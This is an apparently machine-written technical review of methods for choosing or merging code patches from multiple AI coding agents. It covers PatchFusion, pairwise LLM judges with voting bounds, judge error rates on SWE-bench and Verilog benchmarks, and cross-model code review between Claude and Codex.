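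Yang and colleagues gave DeepSeek-V4-Pro their pool of patches from six leaderboard systems to test how much writing another patch can hurt results. The model resolved 396 issues when it chose one of the submitted patches, but 317 when it wrote a final patch of its own.

In 96 cases, the model's output was too malformed to apply to the code. The model also failed on 126 of the 443 issues for which the pool already contained a correct patch, and in 92 of those it had written a new patch that did not work. The other 317 make up its entire score, so it repaired only issues that at least one system had already solved.

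The set-up made the task hard because the model had to write a patch in one response, without opening the project or running anything. A coding agent that edits files directly would avoid most of the formatting failures. The 92 newly invented patches that failed are more worrying, because they show the typical error of synthesis, in which the model replaces a correct patch with a new wrong one.

### Merge repeated edits without a model

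In the same study, Yang and colleagues introduced PatchFusion, which combines pieces of the candidate patches into one patch without running tests or having a model write code. It has four steps.

It first removes exact duplicates and records how many copies of each patch there were. Next, it groups patches that change related code. For patches i and j, which touch the sets of files Fᵢ and Fⱼ, it calculates

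overlap = |Fᵢ ∩ Fⱼ| / |Fᵢ ∪ Fⱼ|

PatchFusion measures the overlap between two patches by dividing the number of files they share by the total number of different files they change. Two patches that each change two files, one of them shared, have an overlap of 1/3. PatchFusion calculates the same ratio for the names that appear in the edited lines, and it can link two patches only if they have some overlap on both measures. It then ranks the groups of linked patches by their total number of copies, their number of distinct patches, how similar those patches are and how few different sets of files they touch. When it compares two groups, the one that leads on more of these measures ranks higher.

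In the third step, PatchFusion picks a representative patch from the winning group, favouring patches with many copies and patches that resemble the others. It may swap this for another patch in the group with better-supported edits in the same files. Finally, it cuts every candidate into small edits, each pairing a stretch of the original code with its replacement, and rebuilds the patch using only edits that appear in at least two distinct patches. It uses the rebuilt version if that version passes a few fixed checks, such as a limit on length.

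Combining patches fixed a bug in Django's command for opening a database session. Django was launching the session with an empty set of environment variables instead of the user's own. The fix needs one edit in the PostgreSQL code and another in the code that all databases share. All six candidate patches failed, some because they made only one of the two edits and others because they added tests or comments without completing the fix. Each edit appeared in three candidates, so PatchFusion kept both, and the combined patch passed the hidden tests.

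On all 500 issues, the rules compare as follows:

| Rule | Issues resolved |
|---|---|
| At least one candidate correct | 443 |
| PatchFusion | 426 |
| PatchFusion without the final merging step | 421 |
| Patch most similar to the others | 403 |
| Best single system | 396 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro chooses a patch | 396 |
| Vote among patches that pass regression tests | 392 |
| Random choice | 388 |
| Vote without tests | 384 |
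| DeepSeek-V4-Pro writes a patch | 317 |

PatchFusion resolved 41 issues that the best single system had missed and failed on 11 that the single system had solved. It took about 3 milliseconds per issue, while DeepSeek took more than a second to choose a patch. Merging resolved only five more issues, so nearly all of the gain over a random choice comes from choosing the right patch. Before merging, PatchFusion missed 22 solvable issues. In 16 of them, it had found the right group of patches but picked the wrong patch from it. Patches in the same group can look alike but differ in one condition that determines whether the bug is fixed.

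Some of the competing methods were also weak. The vote with regression tests follows Agentless but omits its reproduction tests, which accounted for 15 of the 19 issues that Agentless gained from testing. Yang and colleagues did not include a selector agent that can run code, such as ByteDance's. The best rule resolved 85.2% of the issues by combining systems that ran on models such as Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro, but newer single agents have done better.

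Choosing the patch most similar to the others solved 15 more issues than a random choice here, but the same idea did very badly in the tests by Vallecillos-Ruiz and colleagues. The difference is probably due to the quality of the pools, because choosing by similarity favors whatever is most common in the pool. A random patch from the six leaderboard systems was right 78% of the time, whereas most fixes from the small models in the other study were wrong. PatchFusion also depends on agreement between patches. On a set of Java bugs with patches from only one model, the share of solvable bugs that it solved fell from 67.7% with two patches per bug to 57.8% with ten.

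### One pool, three choices

An invented example shows how the rules diverge. A user of a booking program complains that a report leaves out the last day of the chosen period and crashes when the end date is blank. The report compares dates with `<` where it should use `<=`, and it has no default for a blank date. Both faults are in `report.py`. Seven agents each submit a patch, and a committee of reviewers gives each an average score:

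| Patch | What it changes | Score |
|---|---|---|
| 1, 2 and 3 | In `form.py`, adds one day to the end date that the user typed | 6 |
| 4 | In `report.py`, changes `<` to `<=` | 8 |
| 5 | The same as 4, plus a leftover debugging line | 6 |
| 6 | In `report.py`, uses today's date if the end date is blank | 5 |
| 7 | The same as 6, plus a reworded error message | 4 |

The vote picks the `form.py` patch, which has three copies. That patch makes the last day appear, but the program still crashes on a blank date. The committee picks patch 4, a tidy correction that leaves the same crash. PatchFusion's rule groups patches 4 to 7 because they edit the same file and the same variable, and chooses that group because its four patches outnumber the three copies. The rule then keeps the two edits that appear twice, drops the debugging line and the reworded message, and produces the only complete fix.

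The result would reverse if patch 7 had been a complete fix that rewrote both functions in its own way. The vote would still choose the `form.py` patch, but a careful committee could correctly choose patch 7. The merging rule would keep only the change to `<=`, because only one patch would now contain that exact form of the default for a blank date.

Tests would not correct the vote's result in the original pool. A reproduction test that covered both complaints would reject all seven patches, so Agentless would ignore the test and the vote would still choose the `form.py` patch. ByteDance's selector agent might try a blank date, see the crash and reject that patch, but it would have no correct patch to choose instead.

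### When analysts blame different causes

Two different patches can both be correct, but two different explanations of the same symptom usually cannot. In the booking example, three analysts think the form sends the wrong end date, and two think the comparison drops the last day. Applying both fixes, by adding a day and changing `<` to `<=`, would make the report include one day too many. The blank date is a separate fault, so its fix belongs in the final patch whichever analysts are right about the missing day. Whoever combines the analyses therefore has to work out which claims conflict and which can both be true.

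A majority is weak evidence between rival claims. Suppose that three analysts are each right 70% of the time, that their errors are independent, and that a bug has only two possible causes. If two analysts blame the first cause and one blames the second, the odds in favour of the first are

(0.7 × 0.7 × 0.3) : (0.3 × 0.3 × 0.7) = 7 : 3

When three analysts split two to one, the majority is right 70% of the time, which is no better than one analyst alone. If the two who agree are copies that always make the same mistakes, they count as one opinion, and each side is equally likely to be right. The lone analyst is also unlikely to persuade the others, since Hao and colleagues found that agents seldom adopt an answer that only one peer holds.

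Running code can settle the dispute if the two explanations predict different results. In the booking example, someone can call the report function directly with fixed dates, bypassing the form. If the last day is still missing, the form is not the cause, even if most analysts blamed it. If the odds that a lone analyst is right are 3 to 7, and a test that is correct 90% of the time supports that analyst, the odds become 27 to 7, or a 79% chance.

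The weak point is the quality of the tests. In Agentless, 119 of the 213 reproduction tests (56%) rejected the developers' correct fix. Even if such tests rejected every wrong patch, a failure would be weak evidence against a patch, since it would only multiply the odds that the patch is right by 0.56. Passing would be strong evidence that the patch is right.

*Kozuchi Agent* (2026) describes a system that runs the tests from each attempt against the patches from all the others to guard against misconceived tests. The results form a grid with a row for each patch and a column for each attempt's tests. At least two different patches tied for the best score on 304 of the 495 issues the method covered. Some of these ties may be between correct patches, but the rest need another way to decide. *InfCode-C++* (2025) describes a selector that first removes edits that don't affect behaviour and writes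 extra tests, then has models vote only if several patches remain.

An arbiter is useful when no one can write a test that separates the claims. It reads the competing analyses and rules on them, as SLEAN's does. Unlike a vote, it can side with one analyst against several, though it may still be swayed by how many analysts agree or how confidently they write. Gao and Tian hide the number of copies from their selector agents, and the same approach could work for analyses if the arbiter saw each distinct cause once, with its evidence but without a count of its supporters.

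A pipeline can also keep a minority claim until something disproves it. It lists every distinct cause with an observation that would rule it out, such as a log showing that the suspect line never ran, and removes a cause only when that observation appears. None of the systems above does exactly this, but the experiments in *Trae Agent* show that early removal can discard correct patches. With pools of ten patches, filtering by regression tests increased the share of issues with no correct patch by an average of 4.45 percentage points. It also increased the share of issues with only correct patches left by 12 points, so it was still worth using.

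Keeping minority claims can also make selection worse, since o1 chose less well once it had more than about six patches to compare. Keeping one patch for each distinct cause would shorten the list while still including causes that only one analyst found. In the booking example, the selector would compare three patches instead of seven, one each for the form, the comparison and the blank date.

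## Can the final judge recognise a correct patch?

A panel can fail to fix an issue because no agent wrote a correct patch, or because an agent did but the final judge chose an incorrect one. Researchers tell these failures apart by running the hidden tests on every patch, including those the judge rejected.

### How much of the gap a judge can close

*Inference-Time Amplification of Weak Reasoning Models* tests whether a judge can pick out a correct patch, using the 500 issues of SWE-bench Verified. GPT-5.4 nano, a small OpenAI model, resolved 67.0% of the issues in a single run. When it attempted each issue eight times, it produced at least one correct patch for 79.0% of the issues, and the judge chose a correct patch for 76.4%.

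Each patch was first read by five critics, which are separate model calls that each predict whether the patch resolves the issue. The system discarded a patch only if none of its critics predicted success. GPT-5.4 nano then compared the remaining patches in pairs. Before choosing a winner, it had to state what was wrong with the original code, list what each patch changed and look for side effects. It saw each pair in both orders, because models often favour whichever option comes first, and a patch won only if it was chosen both times. The patch with the most wins became the final answer.

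The share of the gap that the judge recovered is

(rate with the judge − rate of one attempt) / (oracle rate − rate of one attempt) = (76.4 − 67.0) / (79.0 − 67.0) = 78.3%

The 67.0% comes from a separate run. The eight stored patches were correct 68.4% of the time on average, and if that is the baseline, the share is about 75%.

The system failed on 118 issues. For 105 of them, the pool contained no correct patch. For the other 13, the judge chose a wrong patch over a correct one, so a perfect judge would have fixed only those 13. Another eight attempts per issue raised the oracle rate, the share of issues with at least one correct patch in the pool, only from 79.0% to 79.2%, or one issue.

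Extra attempts help most on issues that a model solves occasionally. If a model solves an issue one time in ten, eight attempts produce at least one correct patch 57% of the time, and 16 attempts do so 81% of the time. Extra attempts don't help if the model has no chance of solving the issue. The flat oracle rate suggests that GPT-5.4 nano had almost no chance on most of the 105 issues, though 16 attempts cannot prove that.

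The same judging method, with three votes per pair and no critics, worked less well on patches by other models:

| Patches by | Random patch | Most similar to the others | Judge | Oracle rate | Share of gap recovered |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 nano | 68.4% | 70.0% | 75.7% | 79.0% | 69% |
| Qwen3.6-35B-A3B | 53.8% | 57.4% | 67.1% | 76.6% | 58% |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 66.4% | 67.4% | 72.3% | 79.2% | 46% |
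| Gemma 4 31B | 56.0% | 62.6% | 61.0% | 74.8% | 27% |

On Gemma's patches, the judge did worse than a rule of always choosing the shortest patch, which was right 62.8% of the time. The same rule was right only 29.4% of the time on Qwen3.6-35B-A3B's patches, so it is not a safe substitute for judging.

A judge may be unable to close even a large gap between the success rate of one attempt and the oracle rate. Suppose a model writes ten different patches equally often, exactly one of them is wrong, and nothing the judge can see shows which. Counting copies will not reveal the wrong one, however many patches the model writes. The judge needs other information, such as tests or the project's code.

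### How many votes a weak judge needs

A judge that is only slightly better than chance can still become reliable if it votes often enough and its votes are independent. The study proves an upper limit on how often the whole procedure ends with a wrong patch:

chance of a wrong patch ≤ P(no correct patch) + k² (1 − β)ᵐ e^(−2rσ²)

The symbols are:

- k, the number of candidate patches
- P(no correct patch), the chance that none of the k candidates is correct
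- m, the number of critics that read each patch
- β, the chance that one critic rejects a wrong patch
- r, the number of votes on each pair of patches
- σ, the judge's edge, meaning how far above one half its chance of choosing the correct patch over a wrong one is

The second half of the formula is the selection term. A wrong patch gets past all m critics with probability at most (1 − β)ᵐ. If it does, the chance that r votes fail to put a given correct patch ahead of it is at most e^(−2rσ²), by Hoeffding's inequality. There are fewer than k² pairs of a correct and a wrong patch, so multiplying by k² covers them all. If every correct patch beats every wrong one, the patch with the most wins must be correct, because each wrong patch can beat only other wrong patches.

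Take eight candidates, no critics, and a judge that prefers the correct patch 59% of the time, so that σ is 0.09. For the selection term to fall to 5%, r must satisfy

64 e^(−2r × 0.0081) = 0.05, so r = ln(1,280) / 0.0162 ≈ 440

Eight patches form 28 pairs, so the judge would have to cast more than 12,000 votes on a single issue. The number depends heavily on the edge, because halving σ quadruples the votes. These are the requirements for the edges that the study measured for different judges:

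| Task | Correct option preferred | Edge σ | Votes per pair for a 5% selection term |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified, patches only | 54% | 0.04 | about 2,240 |
| SWE-bench Verified, with repository access | 59% | 0.09 | about 440 |
| Programming contests | 68% | 0.18 | about 110 |
| Competition maths | 90% | 0.40 | 23 |

The bound is conservative because it counts 64 pairs, but eight patches contain at most 16 pairs of a correct and a wrong patch, and only seven if a single patch is correct. With seven pairs, the same formula gives about 305 votes per pair. Replacing Hoeffding's inequality with a normal approximation lowers this to about 180. At the three or five votes per pair that real systems use, the bound with an edge of 0.09 is above 1, so it gives no guarantee.

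The bound also assumes that each vote is independent of the others, and votes from one model are not. The experiments with GPT-5.4 nano show how quickly repetition stops helping:

| Votes per pair, no critics | Issues resolved | Cost per issue |
|---|---|---|
| None (random patch) | 68.4% | $0.90 |
| 1 | 75.5% | $0.97 |
| 3 | 76.2% | $1.10 |
| 5 | 76.2% | $1.24 |
| 15 | 75.9% | $1.85 |

Nearly all the gain comes from the first vote. A judge that misreads a pair of patches once tends to misread it again, so 15 votes may contain little more information than one. Repeated errors reduce the number of effective votes in a panel in the same way. Most of the cost in the table comes from writing the eight patches. Judging accounted for 2.8% of the tokens in the main experiment.

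Critics can make the result worse by rejecting correct patches, which the formula assumes never happens. If each of the m critics rejects a correct patch with probability γ, the limit on the error rises by mγ. As a critic, Qwen3.6-27B rejected 4% of wrong patches and 6% of correct ones. Five such critics would shrink the selection term by less than a fifth and add 0.30 to the limit. The GPT-5.4 nano system avoided much of this risk by keeping every patch that at least one critic approved. Its critics raised the resolve rate from 75.8% to 76.4%, a gain of three issues.

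### How often judges accept wrong code

In three tests from 2026, the judge must accept or reject a single piece of code, which is harder than choosing the better of two patches. The judge can err by accepting wrong code (false acceptance) or rejecting correct code (false rejection).

Li (2026), in *Frozen Judges, Moving Agents*, collected patches that 35 configurations of mini-SWE-agent, a very simple coding agent, had written for 250 issues from SWE-bench Verified. Three models judged 8,743 of these patches after reading only the issue and the patch. Across configurations, Gemini 3.5 Flash and GPT-5 mini each accepted a median of about 66% of the wrong patches, and GPT-6 Sol accepted 40%. The median share of correct patches rejected was 9.6% for Gemini 3.5 Flash, 13.1% for GPT-5 mini and 22.2% for GPT-6 Sol.

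The benchmark's tests reject some correct patches, so some acceptances that Li counted as false were right. To check, Li gave GPT-5.5 the developers' fix and tests and had it review a sample of patches. It disagreed with the test result for 41 of 175 failing patches that most of the judges had accepted. Adjusting for these disagreements lowered the average false acceptance rates by only 2 to 4 percentage points, although GPT-5.5 may make the same mistakes as the judges.

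The judges also accepted wrong patches more often when they came from stronger agents. Across agents working on the same issues, Li found a correlation of 0.82 between an agent's resolve rate and the rate at which judges accepted its wrong patches. The judges' false acceptance rates were 21 to 26 percentage points higher for the stronger half of the agents than for the weaker half. Eight configurations of another agent, OpenHands, showed the same pattern. A panel with better agents will therefore write fewer wrong patches, but its judge may catch a smaller share of them.

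Taking the majority verdict of the three judges did not remove this dependence on who had written the patch. Li also tried to correct for it by measuring a judge's error rates on one version of an agent and applying them to the next, but this raised the average error in the estimated improvement between versions from 3.8 to 19.5 percentage points. Designers of a pipeline therefore cannot assume that a judge's measured error rates will hold after they upgrade the agents. Showing the judge the agent's closing report on its own work had no detectable effect on false acceptance.

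Li's judges could not open the project or run anything, but removing those limits did not solve the problem. In *Built on Broken Assumptions (BOBA)*, Cuadron and Gupta (2026) gave each of ten models 2,180 implementations of requested changes to Python projects. Half were correct, and each wrong implementation was paired with a correct one that the same model had written for the same request. The reviewers did not know who had written the code, but they could write and run tests, and each had up to 60 model calls and 45 minutes of running time.

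Overall, the reviewers were right 53% of the time, when guessing would give 50%. Seven were lenient, accepting 77% to 95% of the wrong implementations and rejecting at most 8% of the correct ones. The three OpenAI models were strict, rejecting 41% to 58% of the correct implementations, but they still accepted 40% to 55% of the wrong ones. Claude Opus 5.5 did best, judging both members of a pair correctly 18.8% of the time.

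Cuadron and Gupta's test was hard because agents had submitted each wrong implementation as complete, so the sample leaves out any mistakes the agents had noticed and fixed. The candidates for a final judge in a repair pipeline are filtered in much the same way, since they also come from agents that considered their work done.

Each of the three OpenAI reviewers accepted 68% to 82% of its own wrong implementations but only 37% to 52% of those by other models. The code carried no author's name, so the likely cause is that a model makes the same misreadings when it reviews code as when it writes it. This is a reason not to use one of the analysts' models as the final judge, though the other seven reviewers showed little or no such bias.

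Reviewers of hardware code tended to make the opposite mistake, rejecting correct designs. *RTLReviewBench* (Mahmud, 2026) tested 12 models on 114 pairs of small circuit designs, one correct and one with a bug, written in Verilog, a language for describing hardware. The reviewer saw one design at a time and could not simulate it. Eleven of the 12 models missed at most 3.5% of the bugs, but they rejected between 2% and 59% of the correct designs. Some reviewers misapplied rules of the language, and others invented requirements that were not in the specification.

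Claude Haiku 5.5 judged 97.4% of these designs correctly. The designs ran to at most 134 lines, and each came with its own specification, so the reviewer had all the information it needed in a short text. Most of the bugs came from an older family of models, Qwen2.5-Coder, and many of the correct designs are public and may have been in the reviewers' training data. Opus 5.5, a newer and stronger model, did much worse in the tests by Cuadron and Gupta, which suggests that project size and the subtlety of the mistakes matter more than the choice of judge.

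The table puts the three tests on one scale. Suppose that a patch has a 70% chance of being correct before anyone reviews it. Bayes' rule gives the chance after the verdict:

| Judge and test | False acceptance | False rejection | Chance correct if accepted | Chance correct if rejected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.5 Flash, Li | 65.7% | 9.6% | 76% | 40% |
| GPT-6 Sol, Li | 40.0% | 22.2% | 82% | 46% |
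| Claude Opus 5.5, Cuadron and Gupta | 77.0% | 7.8% | 74% | 44% |
| GPT-6 Astra, Cuadron and Gupta | 40.4% | 58.4% | 71% | 70% |
| GPT-4.1, Mahmud | 1.8% | 58.8% | 98% | 58% |
| Claude Haiku 5.5, Mahmud | 3.5% | 1.8% | 98% | 4% |

A lenient judge's approval is weak evidence that a patch is correct, but its rare rejections are worth following up. GPT-6 Astra's verdict barely changed the odds of correctness, whether it approved or rejected. Unlike a lenient judge, GPT-4.1 provides strong evidence when it approves a small circuit design and weak evidence when it rejects one.

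Judges did poorly in these tests, yet one system recovered three quarters of the gap on SWE-bench Verified, probably in part because choosing between two patches is easier than judging one. On a set of school maths problems with eight candidate answers each, the judge in *Inference-Time Amplification* reached 75.5% by comparing pairs and 62.8% by scoring answers one at a time. Scoring gave the top mark to more than one answer on 93% of the problems, so the scores could not decide between them. DEIBase, which scores each patch separately, may have the same problem. Wrong patches may also be easier to spot when they come from GPT-5.4 nano, which is a weaker coder than the best agents in Li's sample.

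### Evidence from running the code

A model judge does not improve results where a reliable check exists. In Blocksworld, a planning puzzle about stacking blocks, a simple program can verify plans. With five candidate plans per puzzle, that program and a committee of model judges both reached 99.0%, but the committee used about six times as many tokens. On programming contest problems, filtering programs with the published example tests gave 75.2%, the same as asking a model to judge them.

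Most issues come with no such check, so the judge has to write its own. In the experiment by Cuadron and Gupta, reviewers ran tests that exercised the code in 94% to 98% of reviews, but they were no more accurate in those reviews than overall. The wrong implementation failed a reviewer's tests and the correct one passed them in only 2% to 13% of pairs. In a separate trial, four models wrote tests from the request alone, before seeing any code. The developers' correct implementation passed only 30% to 56% of the test suites.

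A model that misreads the request will write tests with the same mistake, so tests from someone who knows what the program should do are much more useful. When hidden tests rejected an agent's work, Cuadron and Gupta tried telling the agent only that verification had failed. Agents repaired 28% to 60% of the newly failing tests by the end of the next request with this message, compared with 8% to 30% without it.

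### More context, and reasoning before the verdict

A judge that sees only a patch has no information about how the rest of the project uses the code. *Inference-Time Amplification of Weak Reasoning Models* had Qwen3.6-27B generate eight patches per issue, then judge the same patches with and without access to the repository. With access, the judge preferred the correct patch 59% of the time, up from 54%. The resolve rate rose from 67.0% to 69.6%, a gain of 13 issues, and the recovered share of the gap rose from 24% to 40%. Each judgment also took much longer.

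Those two shares imply that a patch picked at random would be right about 63% of the time. The study reports 66.4% for a random patch by this model, with the same oracle rate of 79.2%. If the pool is the same, as it appears to be, the shares are about 5% and 25%. Context still gains 13 issues, but the judge without it was barely better than a random choice. The judging set-up in the earlier comparison of four models reached 72.3% on this model's patches, so other differences between judges can matter more than access to the repository.

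A simpler change is to have the judge give its reasons before its verdict. Mahmud found that when the answer format put the verdict before the explanation, some models wrote a verdict, worked through the design and then contradicted themselves. Swapping the order raised accuracy by 8 points on average for three weaker models. Telling them to trace the logic step by step, while still giving the verdict first, lowered it by 1 point. The two changes together raised GPT-4.1's accuracy from 70% to 86%. They made little difference to models that already reason at length before answering.

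Asking the same model again did not help. Mahmud drew five answers from each of three models, and all five agreed on 93% to 94% of the designs. Taking a majority vote lowered accuracy by 0 to 1.3 points.

### Limits on what a judge may overrule

A designer can restrict when the judge's opinion counts instead of making the judge more accurate. Zhang, Goel and Ahmad (2026) tested this in *When the Judge Should Not Decide*, using maths problems and questions answered from a set of documents. A small model wrote several answers to each question, and another small model, DeepSeek-R1 7B, judged them.

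For the document questions, the default is the majority answer. The judge's preferred answer replaces it only if that answer appears word for word in the documents and the majority answer does not. If neither appears, the system can use a newly written answer, provided that this one does appear. The table gives the percentage of questions that each rule answered correctly:

| Rule | 500 maths problems | 300 document questions | 30 further document questions |
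|---|---|---|---|
| First answer | 55.4 | 15.3 | 13.3 |
| Majority | 55.8 | 15.3 | 20.0 |
| Judge decides freely | 56.8 | 15.7 | 10.0 |
| Judge needs evidence | 58.2 | 17.3 | 26.7 |

On the last 30 questions, the judge scored half as much as the majority when it could decide freely. Under the evidence rule, the system departed from the majority on eight questions and never replaced a correct majority answer with a wrong one. But the majority was right on only six questions, so the system had few chances to make that mistake.

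The comparison also gives the evidence rule an advantage, because in four of the eight departures it used a newly written answer that the other rules could not choose. On the maths problems, the system took the new answer whenever it passed a consistency check and otherwise kept the majority answer, so the judge's preference played no part. That 2.4-point gain over the majority is evidence for making another checked attempt, not about limiting a judge.

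Zhang and colleagues did not test code. A comparable rule for patches would keep the patch with the most votes unless the judge could produce a test that this patch fails and another candidate passes. This would prevent the judge from overturning a correct patch merely because another one reads better. The judge could still overturn it with a mistaken test, and more than half of the reproduction tests in Agentless rejected the developers' own fix. The rule might also prevent the judge from overruling most wrong patches. If its tests distinguished correct patches from wrong ones as rarely as the reviewers' tests did in the study by Cuadron and Gupta, it could justify overruling a wrong patch at most 13% of the time.

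## Does a second agent's review improve a finished draft?

A reviewer gets one draft and may rewrite it, whereas a final judge picks from several finished patches. Many developers now have one company's coding agent review another's work in this way. The reviewer can fix a wrong draft, but it can also cause a regression by making a correct draft wrong. As with revision rounds, a better writer produces more correct drafts, so the reviewer has fewer chances to help and more chances to cause regressions.

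### Claude and Codex in both orders

In *Cross-Model LLM Code Review*, Xiang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested whether it matters which model writes the code and which reviews it. They had Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5 write Python solutions to 116 medium and hard problems from LiveCodeBench, a collection of programming-contest problems with hidden tests. They ran GPT-5.5 in OpenAI's Codex and call it Codex. The problems were newer than either model's training data.

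Each reviewer received the problem and the draft but could not run any code. Its prompt told it to look for bugs, missing edge cases and inefficiencies, and to return a complete program, either the original or a corrected version. With each model working alone, reviewing itself and reviewing the other, there were six conditions:

| Writer | Reviewer | Tasks passed | Pass rate | Fixed | Broken | Cost per task | Time per task |
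|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude | none | 106 | 91.4% | | | $0.23 | 86 s |
| Claude | Claude | 106 | 91.4% | 3 | 3 | $0.39 | 136 s |
| Claude | Codex | 96 | 82.8% | 3 | 13 | $0.38 | 118 s |
| Codex | none | 83 | 71.6% | | | $0.19 | 39 s |
| Codex | Codex | 98 | 84.5% | 21 | 6 | $0.31 | 68 s |
| Codex | Claude | 104 | 89.7% | 26 | 5 | $0.44 | 112 s |

Claude's review improved Codex's drafts a great deal. It fixed 26 of the 33 wrong drafts (79%) but broke 5 of the 83 correct ones (6%). Codex also improved its drafts by reviewing them itself, fixing 64% of the wrong ones and breaking 7% of the correct ones.

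Only ten of Claude's drafts were wrong, and 106 were correct. Claude and Codex, reviewing the same drafts, each fixed three of the wrong ones, but Claude broke 3 of the correct ones and Codex broke 13. Because correct drafts outnumbered wrong ones 10.6 to 1, review increases the number of correct drafts only if the reviewer fixes wrong drafts at more than 10.6 times the rate at which it breaks correct ones. Codex's fix rate was about 2.4 times its break rate.

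The best pairing, Codex's drafts reviewed by Claude, passed two fewer tasks than Claude's unreviewed drafts, cost almost twice as much and took 30% longer. For a team that has to use Codex as the writer, having Codex review its own drafts costs about $0.95 for each additional task solved, compared with $1.40 for Claude's review.

Xiang and colleagues compared conditions with McNemar's test, which counts only the tasks on which two conditions disagree. When Codex reviewed Claude's drafts, there were 3 fixes and 13 regressions. If fixes and regressions were equally likely, a split at least that uneven would occur 2.1% of the time. Correcting for the number of comparisons raises the p-value to 0.046. For Codex's drafts, the corrected p-values are 0.001 with Claude as the reviewer and 0.022 with Codex as the reviewer. The two mixed orders passed 104 and 96 tasks, a difference with a p-value of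 0.14, so the experiment does not establish that one order is better than the other.

### What the reviewers changed

In one case, Codex replaced a working sorted-list method for computing medians with a heap-based one that failed. In another, Claude broke its own correct solution by rewriting how it handled a boundary case. The helpful edits tended to be smaller. For example, Codex fixed one of its own drafts just by restoring some values it had deleted from a data structure.

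Xiang and colleagues suggest that a reviewer should first decide whether to intervene, and should keep the writer's structure when in doubt. Their prompt may have encouraged rewriting, because it asked about inefficiencies and required a full program every time. They read only selected cases and did not count how often each model rewrote a draft from scratch.

At least one of Claude's fixes only removed formatting marks around a Codex solution that had prevented the test program from reading it. If several of Codex's 33 failures were of this kind, the experiment overstates how well Claude finds bugs, and a few lines of ordinary code could have made those corrections.

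The results also come from one run per condition with one pair of models, on self-contained problems with complete specifications. Issues in real projects are vaguer, and the reviewer has to work out how the changed code interacts with files it may not have opened.

A smaller experiment showed the opposite pattern. Xu and Chen (2026), in *Cross-Provider Review as a Runtime Contract for Coding Agents*, had Claude and Codex review each other's answers to 20 questions about a real codebase. Codex raised a point worth acting on in 6 of its 10 reviews, and Claude did so in 2 of its 10. These results don't show which model is the better reviewer, because the two groups had different mixes of tasks and a single Claude model judged which points mattered. Xu and Chen also found a fault that any review pipeline could have. In simulated tests, an early version of their software recorded a review as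 complete and clean even when only 1% of the text had reached the reviewer.

### Is it the different model or the better one?

A second model could help because it misses different errors than the writer does, or because it is a better reviewer. *When Does a Second Model Help?* (Song, 2026) tried to isolate the effect of using a different model. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote ten code modules, ten technical tutorials and ten presentation scripts, all in Korean, and five errors were planted in each, 150 in total. Song ran 900 review sessions under ten conditions, using Claude itself, GPT-5.4, Gemini 2.5 Pro and the cheaper Gemini 2.5 Flash as reviewers. They listed errors without editing anything.

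The main comparison was between two pairs of reviewers. Two Claude sessions, neither with access to the conversation in which Claude had written the text, together found 64 of the 150 errors (42.7%). One Claude session and one GPT-5.4 session together found significantly more, 85 (56.7%). In this mixed pair, Claude found 56 errors and GPT-5.4 found 64, with 35 in common.

Replacing the second Claude review with one from GPT-5.4 brings in a different model and possibly a stronger one, so Song also compared the mixed pair with two GPT-5.4 reviews. On the 145 errors in texts where every session had worked, the mixed pair found 82 and the GPT-5.4 pair found 76. The 95% confidence interval for this difference runs from −2.1 to 10.3 percentage points, so much of the improvement over two Claude reviews may come from GPT-5.4 being better at the task.

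The other results are equally ambiguous. Gemini 2.5 Flash, also a different model from the writer, scored no higher than Claude in a fresh session, which suggests that using a different model is not enough. But two Claude sessions shared 52% of the errors that either found, while a Claude session and a GPT-5.4 session shared 46%. The lower overlap is consistent with less correlated errors, but it could also result from the models finding different numbers of errors.

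To separate the two explanations, a study needs several writers, reviewers that each check drafts from every writer, and some reviewers that are equally strong. Song used only one writer. Xiang and colleagues used two, but Claude was both the stronger writer and the more successful reviewer, so its success in reviewing Codex's drafts fits either explanation.

Song's scoring may also have favoured GPT-5.4. A program matched findings to the planted errors partly by shared keywords, and the descriptions of those errors were in Korean. In the run behind the main result, 20 of the 30 Claude reviews were in English, so the program may have missed some correct findings. The mixed pairs did find more errors in all three runs, between 44.7% and 56.7%, compared with 30.0% to 42.7% for the Claude pairs.

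The evidence for using a second model was even weaker for code. Song's main score, F1, combines the share of planted errors that a reviewer finds with the share of its findings that match a planted error. On code, Claude in a fresh session scored higher than GPT-5.4 (40.7 to 37.2), mainly because Claude raised fewer false alarms. On tutorials, GPT-5.4 scored higher (42.1 to 24.5).

More reviews added little. Adding Gemini 2.5 Pro as a third reviewer raised the number of errors found from 85 to 87. Asking Claude to check again in the same conversation gave an F1 of 21.7, compared with 28.6 for a fresh session.

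Different training can also cause new mistakes. By a rough keyword count, about 9% of the false alarms from the outside models reflected gaps in their knowledge, and in most of those the model claimed that a real tool or feature did not exist. A reviewer that edits code could make the same mistake and remove a working call to a recent library.

### When the reviewer rejects correct code

A reviewer can only fix faults it notices, and it will sometimes report faults that aren't there. In *What Do Explanations and Fixes Add to LLM Code Review?*, Farrag (2026) measured the results of both correct and mistaken rejections. Six smaller models, including GPT-6 Luna and Claude Haiku 5.5, reviewed short Python and Java programs and had to explain each rejection and supply a fix. When the models rightly rejected a buggy program, their fixes passed the tests in 93.1% of 3,643 reviews. Under the two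 strictest sets of tests, the figure was 85.1%.

The models also wrote 406 fixes for programs that the benchmarks listed as correct, and 71 of the fixes (17.5%) failed the tests or did not run. However, many of these programs had real defects, such as wrong results for very large integers. Excluding those programs leaves 121 fixes, of which 35 (28.9%) damaged the program.

In Farrag's corrected figures, the models rejected 5.9% of the truly correct programs. The figures suggest that whether it is worthwhile to apply every fix without checking it depends on how many programs are buggy. If 10 of 100 programs are buggy, the reviewer would repair about 9 and break between 1 and 2. If only one is buggy, it would repair that one at best and still break between 1 and 2.

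These models missed fewer than 1% of the bugs, which were planted in short programs. Agents' own mistakes in larger projects are much harder to spot, as the reviewers' near-chance accuracy in the study by Cuadron and Gupta shows. When reviewing such mistakes, the models would make fewer repairs but still raise false alarms.

The ratio of repairs to damage has probably improved since the previous generation of models. In *Evaluating Large Language Models for Code Review* (2025), GPT-4o corrected at most 67.8% of the incorrect programs and gave wrong suggestions for up to 24.8% of the correct ones. If both rates held in the same set-up, applying its suggestions would have lowered accuracy whenever more than about 73% of the original programs were correct.

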